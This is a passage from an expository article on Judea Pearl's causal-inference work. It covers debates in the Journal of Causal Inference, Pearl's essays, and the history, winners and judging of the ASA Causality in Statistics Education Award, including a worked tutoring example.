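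In *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes* (2015), Thoemmes tried millions of combinations of positive and negative arrow strengths and compared the bias with and without adjustment. He treated a difference below 0.05 as negligible.

| Diagram | Adjustment better | Little difference | Adjustment worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-structure, correlated hidden causes | 6% | 81% | 13% |
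| Butterfly | 62.5% | 32.5% | 5% |
| Butterfly, correlated hidden causes | 50% | 41% | 9% |

The first row favors Pearl slightly, and the other two favor Ding and Miratrix. But in the third diagram, the harmful cases increased the bias by a large amount, 2.42 on average. These percentages describe a grid of possible numbers. Nobody knows how often real studies fall in each part of that grid, so the percentages don't show which policy is safer in practice.

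Everyone accepted the algebra, but they still disagreed about what to do when nobody is sure of the diagram. Thoemmes agreed with Pearl that researchers should draw one first, because a researcher who adjusts for everything never finds out whether theirs was one of the bad cases. He admitted, though, that he and some colleagues had recently spent many hours drawing a diagram for a study of chronic pain and depression and still adjusted for every variable measured before treatment.

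### Dawid's alternative

A longer debate began in 2021, when Philip Dawid, the editor who had accepted Pearl's 1995 paper on diagrams, proposed treating causal inference as a branch of decision theory. Someone deciding whether to take a drug needs to predict what will happen under each choice, which in Dawid's view requires no counterfactuals. His diagrams include an extra variable that records whether the treatment arose naturally or someone set it.

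Pearl defended counterfactuals in a reply that the journal filed as an editorial (Journal of Causal Inference, *Volume 10, Issue 1*, 2022). Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, answered that Pearl's attachment to diagrams without the extra variable had led him to misunderstand the proposal. Ilya Shpitser, Thomas Richardson and James Robins joined in, and Dawid was still replying in 2024. By his own account he had pursued the approach "pretty much single-handedly", so the journal gave a lot of room to a minority view.

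### Pearl's column

Pearl had a regular column in the journal where he could write what he liked. Pearl (2020), in *Causal, Casual, and Curious (2013-2020)*, collected 14 short pieces from what he called the journal's "fun section" and said that writing "unmediated by editors or reviewers" had been liberating. These pieces make up most of his output in the journal. RePEc lists them alongside the research articles, so a reader who finds one there can't tell that it wasn't reviewed.

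Titles such as "The Curse of Free-Will and the Paradox of Inevitable Regret", "Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?" and "Lord's Paradox Revisited – (Oh Lord! Kumbaya!)" give an idea of the tone. Lord's paradox concerns two statisticians who study students' weights at the start and end of a school year. One finds that men and women gained the same amount on average. The other compares men and women who started at the same weight and finds that the men ended up heavier. Pearl argues that both can be right because the first measures the total effect of sex on weight gain, while the second measures only the part that does not pass through starting weight.

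Pearl (2021) used the journal to argue about artificial intelligence in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, a five-page essay that grew out of a July 2020 post on Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice. The essay starts with a lecture whose speaker held that all knowledge comes from observed data, directly or through genes and culture. If so, researchers could in principle reach human-level intelligence by giving a simple learning system enough data and time, as evolution did. Pearl calls this approach "data fitting" and contrasts it with "data interpreting", which uses data together with a model of the process that produced them.

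He gives three reasons for wanting both. The first is speed. Evolution is slow, and in the early months of COVID-19 the data were sparse and unreliable, so people had to act on what they already knew about epidemics. Prior theory also helps researchers decide which data to collect. The second reason is that a system must store its knowledge in some form, and some forms can't be used to answer questions about interventions, however much data went into them, so researchers should study what each form allows. Finally, people who use a system's conclusions think in the language of cause and effect, so its designers need to know that language too.

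An addendum describes an email exchange with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, about whether causal reasoning is one more built-in assumption that helps machine learning generalize, or machine learning is a tool for causal inference. Pearl takes the second view. He argues that it is probably impossible to find a needle in a haystack "if you haven't seen a needle before", and that most machine learning researchers have never seen a causal model at work.

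The essay has no theorem or experiment, and it argues against an extreme position. Its second argument is the strongest because it rests on Pearl's mathematical results about what each rung of the ladder of causation requires. The first overlooks a shortcut that Pearl later acknowledged, which is that language models picked up causal knowledge from human writing. In 2026 the journal published another paper on this subject, "Do LLMs act as repositories of causal knowledge?" by Nick Huntington-Klein and Eleanor Murray.

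### The journal in 2026

The editors-in-chief are now Bareinboim, Jin Tian and Iván Díaz. The first two came from Pearl's laboratory, and Díaz wrote a paper with van der Laan for the journal's second issue. Pearl, Imai, Petersen and van der Laan have moved to an advisory board. Peng Ding, who disagreed with Pearl about M-bias, is on the editorial board.

Anyone can read the journal for free. The Directory of Open Access Journals has listed it since 2020, according to the University of Patras library's page *Journal of Causal Inference*. Authors pay €1,050 for each accepted article. This fee gives the publisher a reason to publish more papers, which may have contributed to the growth since 2021, but interest in causal inference was also rising.

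The Journal of Causal Inference's website lists an impact factor of 1.8 for 2024, meaning that papers from the previous two years were cited an average of 1.8 times that year. Citation habits differ between fields, so measures that adjust for this are more informative, but here they give different results. The Journal Citation Indicator is 0.65, where 1 is average, while a similar measure from the Scopus database is 1.11. Judging by these figures, it is an established specialist journal with roughly average influence.

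The *Journal of Causal Inference* shares much of its subject matter and many of its people with *Observational Studies*, published by the University of Pennsylvania Press. In 2024 Penn Press listed Imai, Sekhon, van der Laan, Díaz and Ding on the editorial board of *Observational Studies* and Imbens on its advisory committee. In October 2022 *Observational Studies* published interviews with Heckman, Robins, Rubin and Pearl. Van der Laan also edits *The International Journal of Biostatistics*, another De Gruyter title, with two colleagues.

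Economics has been slower to accept diagrams. Reviewing 2022, Pearl said he was most disappointed by the "graph-avoiding frameworks" of Rubin, Joshua Angrist, Imbens and Heckman, which he thought still dominated causal analysis in the field. But in 2025 The Econometrics Journal, a mainstream journal, devoted an issue to the subject, titled *Philip G. Wright, Directed Acyclic Graphs, and Instrumental Variables*. It reprinted work by Wright, an economist and the father of Sewall Wright, alongside a paper by Paul Hünermund and Bareinboim on causal inference in econometrics. Jaap Abbring, one of the issue's three editors, had been an associate editor of Pearl's journal ten years earlier.

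## The Causality in Statistics Education Award

With his third project, Pearl tried to reach beyond the causal researchers his journal served to people who teach statistics. He gave part of his Turing Award money to the American Statistical Association (ASA), which in November 2012 announced an annual $5,000 prize for whoever did the most to bring causal inference into introductory statistics courses. The first winner received it in 2013.

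To argue for the prize, Pearl told Wasserstein how much causal inference had grown at the Joint Statistical Meetings (JSM), the large annual conference of statisticians in North America. The program listed 13 papers on the subject in 2002 and 73 in 2012, an increase of about 19% a year. Yet Pearl said the subject was "totally absent" from statistics textbooks and from *Amstat News*, the ASA membership magazine that ran the interview.

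The count is rough. Four months earlier, a greeting on the Causality blog had described the same 73 items as "papers and meetings" and linked to a keyword search of the program. The items included a day-long course by Petersen, van der Laan and Sherri Rose, and a tutorial by Pearl himself. Neither figure is adjusted for changes in the size of the conference. Still, a few courses and tutorials can't account for a fivefold rise. The rise came before the ASA gave its first prize and before the *Journal of Causal Inference* published its first issue, so neither can have caused it. Pearl didn't claim that they had; he wanted teaching to catch up with research that was already growing.

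Pearl had modest material in mind, "perhaps a video or a 100-page booklet", that would convince every instructor that causation is easy and that they could teach it "for fun and profit". There would be profit in it because most people who consult statisticians want to know about causes.

### What students had to learn

The main criterion was whether the material taught students four skills. An invented school of 200 students can illustrate them. Half the students have weak earlier grades, half have strong ones, and some get tutoring before an exam.

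| Earlier grades | Tutored | Not tutored |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80 students, average score 60 | 20 students, average score 50 |
| Strong | 20 students, average score 85 | 80 students, average score 80 |
| All | 100 students, average score 65 | 100 students, average score 74 |

1. Students should be able to tell causal claims from associational ones. "Tutored students scored 9 points lower" is associational, and true. "Tutoring lowers scores" is causal, and the bottom row doesn't establish it.
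2. They should be able to write down the quantity they want and the assumptions they are prepared to defend. Here the quantity is the average score if everyone had tutoring minus the average if nobody did, which is E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)] in Pearl's notation and E[Y(1) − Y(0)] in potential outcomes. One possible assumption is that earlier grades are the only common cause of tutoring and exam scores.
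3. In simple cases, they should be able to decide whether to control for other variables, and for which ones, and then get an estimate from the data. Under that assumption they should adjust for earlier grades, which gives 0.5 × (60 − 50) + 0.5 × (85 − 80) = 7.5. Tutoring raises scores by 7.5 points.
4. They should be able to work out whether their assumptions have consequences that data can check. Suppose a student's diagram allows family income to affect exam scores only through earlier grades and tutoring. Then richer and poorer students with the same grades and the same tutoring should have the same average score. If they don't, something in the diagram is wrong, and the 7.5 may be wrong too.

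The judges also considered whether the material would help instructors learn these basics themselves and prepare them to teach undergraduates and beginning graduate students.

Someone on Twitter asked the ASA whether the judges would "even" consider entries that used the Neyman-Rubin (potential outcomes) model. "Of course!" Pearl replied on the Causality blog, noting that the second skill allows counterfactuals, equations or graphs. But he warned that the judges would evaluate every nomination on all four skills. The fourth is awkward for a course that uses only potential outcomes, because ignorability by itself usually yields no testable predictions, whereas d-separation yields a list of them from a diagram. The criteria were therefore probably easier to satisfy with diagrams.

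Later that year, in a discussion on Gelman's blog, Pearl told skeptics that the prize did not call for "fancy formal methods". He wanted courses to build on the intuition students already have, so that they could solve simple problems with confidence "(not like their professors)". He thought students still needed some mathematics, because scientists have intuitions about separate parts of a problem and must fit them together and eventually combine them with data.

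### Who paid

Microsoft Research offered to double the prize to $10,000 for 2014. According to Amstat News' *Causality in Statistics Education Prize Winners Announced*, the ASA planned to split it between an advanced graduate course and elementary undergraduate material. By March 2014, Amstat News' *Nominations Invited for Causality in Statistics Education Award* instead offered either one prize of $10,000 or two of $5,000. That summer the ASA announced a single winning course and no separate undergraduate prize. The 2014 round was probably the award's best chance to put money toward its stated purpose.

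The ASA offered $10,000 again for 2015. Google was also a sponsor by 2016, when two winners received $5,000 each. In 2017 and 2018, the total prize was back to $5,000 each year. If the ASA paid what it advertised, it gave out $45,000 in the first six years.

The award probably has no permanent endowment. According to the American Statistical Association's nomination form, the prize began with Pearl's donation and was "continued by support from Microsoft Research and Google". The ASA credits those companies in its announcements without mentioning a fund. At a payout of 4% a year, a permanent $5,000 prize would need a $125,000 endowment, and with one the ASA would have had little reason to look for sponsors within a year.

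### The winners

| Year | Winner | Work | Stated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Felix Elwert | Two-day course, "Causal Inference with Directed Acyclic Graphs" | Graduate students and applied researchers |
| 2014 | Maya Petersen and Laura Balzer | Course, "Introduction to Causal Inference" | None |
| 2015 | Tyler VanderWeele | Book, *Explanation in Causal Inference* | None |
| 2016 | Onyebuchi Arah | Ten-week course, "Logic, Causation, and Probability" | Graduate |
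| 2016 | Arvid Sjölander | One-week course, and a one-day course on diagrams | Doctoral students; medical doctors |
| 2017 | Ilya Shpitser | Course material | Master's |
| 2018 | Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf | Open-access textbook, *Elements of Causal Inference* | None |
| 2019 | Peter Steiner, with a co-recipient | Course, "Design and Analysis of Quasi-Experiments for Causal Inference" | None |
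| 2021 | Jason Roy | Not specified | None |

Elwert, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, won against ten other nominations. The judges thought his course met their criteria of rigor, breadth and accessibility. Students learn to distinguish confounding from over-control (adjusting for something through which the treatment works) and from selection bias, including M-bias. Anyone could download the slides, which cover about eight hours of lectures.

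In 2014 the prize money doubled and the number of nominations fell to four. Petersen and Balzer won mainly for the "teachability" of their Berkeley course and its appeal to many disciplines, according to Amstat News' *2014 Causality in Statistics Education Prize Winners Announced*. Their students work through a "causal roadmap", a fixed series of steps from a question to an estimate, and do labs in the programming language R.

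Amstat News' *2016 Causality in Statistics Education Prize Awarded* (2016) describes Sjölander's course for epidemiologists, which includes *inverse probability weighting*, another way to do the calculation in the tutoring example. This method gives each person a weight of one divided by the probability of the treatment that person got. Of the 100 weak students, 80 had tutoring, so each of those counts as 1.25 students. Only 20 of the 100 strong students had it, so each of those counts as 5. The tutored students in each group now represent 100 students, and the average for tutored students becomes 72.5. The same procedure gives 65 for untutored students, so the difference is again 7.5 points. The method is most useful when there are too many variables to divide people into groups.

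Shpitser, who with Pearl had proved the do-calculus complete, wrote for master's students with a background in machine learning and data science, according to Amstat News' *2017 Causality in Statistics Award Winner Announced*. Amstat News' *2018 Causality in Statistics Education Prize Winners Announced* (2018) praised the three winners' textbook for connecting machine learning with causal inference. The University of Pennsylvania announced Roy's selection for 2021 without naming a course or book.

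The ASA kept describing the award as one for introductory courses, but every winning course whose level the announcements state was for graduate students or professionals. One likely reason is that few undergraduate courses on causal inference existed to nominate. A researcher who designs a graduate seminar can fill it with causal inference, while a first-year statistics course usually has a crowded syllabus with perhaps a week to spare.

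The winners used more than one notation. The courses by Elwert, Arah, Sjölander and Shpitser all combine diagrams with counterfactuals or potential outcomes. The University of Maryland's *Dr. Peter Steiner Receives the Causality in Statistics Education Award* (2019) reported a more surprising choice, Steiner's course on quasi-experiments. These are studies in which nobody randomizes the treatment but circumstances do something similar, as when a school tutors everyone below a cutoff score. In 2012 Pearl had accused "quasi-experimentalists" such as the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke of trying to hijack econometrics. He objected that they relied on instrumental variables, which affect the treatment but have no other connection with the outcome, without teaching readers how to state or defend the assumptions behind them. A course on quasi-experiments can teach those skills,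 so the choice of Steiner need not contradict Pearl's complaint, but it does suggest that the judges did not reward only Pearl's own methods.

### The judges

Judea Pearl co-chaired the first selection committee with Dennis Pearl, a statistician then at Ohio State University, who also represented CAUSE, a consortium for undergraduate statistics education. The other members were Petersen, Larry Wasserman of Carnegie Mellon, Daniel Kaplan of Macalester College and Michael Posner of Villanova University.

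Petersen won the prize the next year. The 2014 announcement doesn't list the judges, so it is unclear whether she stepped aside. She was a judge again in 2016, and by then Elwert and VanderWeele had joined the committee. Past winners made up five of the nine judges in 2017 and four of the six in 2018, when the other two were the co-chairs. Several winners also had ties to Judea Pearl. Petersen edited the journal with him, Arah taught at UCLA, and Shpitser had been his co-author.

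Prize winners often become judges, and in a small field most of the qualified people know each other. The more important effect of using past winners may have been on the level of the material. Kaplan, who taught at an undergraduate college, and Posner were no longer judges by 2018. Apart from the co-chairs, all four judges were now past winners, and at least three (Arah, Elwert and Shpitser) had won for material aimed at graduate students.

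### Has the award lapsed?

It is unclear who won in 2020, or whether anyone has won since 2021. The ASA kept asking for nominations in 2023 (Amstat News, *Award Committees Seek Applications, Nominations*), 2024, and 2025 (Amstat News, *Nominations Sought for Causality in Statistics Education Award*). But the award does not appear in the ASA's booklets listing the honors for each summer's JSM (*Awards & Lectures*, 2024; *Awards and Lectures*, 2025; *2026 Awards + Lectures*, 2026).

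The award's absence from the booklets doesn't prove that nobody won, because they also leave out the Wray Jackson Smith Scholarship, which the ASA had advertised next to the causality award in 2023. The evidence that nobody won is stronger for 2026, because *Amstat News*'s index of articles about Pearl has no call for nominations after March 2025. The award may well have stopped after that call.

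### What changed in the classroom

By 2018 Pearl thought that the prize had helped graduate teaching but had not changed undergraduate courses. In the ASA's 2013 and 2014 announcements, he called the new tools "totally absent" from statistics textbooks. From 2016 to 2018 he said only that "most" educators and textbooks left them out. This slightly softer wording is poor evidence that textbooks had improved, because the ASA printed almost the same quotation three times.

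There isn't much of a baseline. In 2012 Chen and Pearl surveyed how six influential econometrics textbooks handled causal concepts mathematically. On the Causality blog, Pearl described the books as being in "a painful recovery" from a period in which economists had reduced their models to regressions. He thought serious research in econometrics had mostly left that period behind, but textbook authors had not. The survey supports his point that teaching lagged behind research, but it covers economics, not statistics, and Pearl was about to donate the prize.

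Later evidence is more encouraging. Cinelli and colleagues describe a dramatic change over the last three decades, with graduate and undergraduate programs in statistics and the fields that use it now regularly including methods courses devoted solely to causal inference. This suggests more progress at the undergraduate level than Pearl's 2018 verdict did. But it is not quite the change he funded the award to encourage, which was to bring causal inference into the introductory course that nearly every statistics student takes. Separate courses reach only the students who choose them.

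*Causal Language and Statistics Instruction* (Hill, Perrett and colleagues, 2024) observes that most current statistics courses already include some material relevant to causal inference, for example when they cover randomized experiments. The paper also reports a randomized experiment that tested whether the wording of a study's results affects how readily students see a causal claim in them. Wording mattered much less than which study the students were reading about. If students judge causal claims largely by the topic, many of them have not yet learned the first of Pearl's four skills.

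The prize probably contributed little to any of this, though it's hard to say how much. The growth in research had begun long before, and a contest that attracted four nominations in its second year can't have changed many instructors' plans. Most winners also seem to have been teaching their courses or writing their books anyway. The prize could still direct instructors to good material, much of it free, and show them that the ASA approved of it. That would help those who already wanted to teach the subject, but it would do less for the instructors Pearl most wanted to reach, who were afraid of the subject.

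### A prize two hundred times as large

Research on causal inference has attracted far more prize money than teaching it. In 2022, five researchers in the field won the first Rousseeuw Prize for Statistics, created by Peter Rousseeuw, a statistician at KU Leuven in Belgium. The prize was worth $1 million, 200 times Pearl's $5,000 teaching prize. The King Baudouin Foundation's *First Rousseeuw Prize awarded to Causal Inference* (2022) names the recipients as James Robins, who received half, and Miguel Hernán, Thomas Richardson, Andrea Rotnitzky and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen, who shared the rest.

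Pearl was not among the five, although Robins had worked with him on the back-door criterion for sequences of treatments, and Hernán, Robins and Richardson have all written for his journal. Much of what statisticians value in causal inference came from the tradition that Robins started in epidemiology. In 2025 a committee representing several statistical societies gave Robins its Distinguished Achievement Award for "helping create the modern field of causal inference". The next year it gave the award to Wasserman, a former judge of Pearl's prize, whose lecture was on causal inference.

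The American Statistical Association's own honors show a similar preference for research. In its booklets for 2024 to 2026, it credits nine new fellows with work on causal inference or causal methods. In the same three years, it gave its Waller awards for teaching to five people. It honored one of them partly for bringing machine learning into statistics, but none of the five citations mentions causation.
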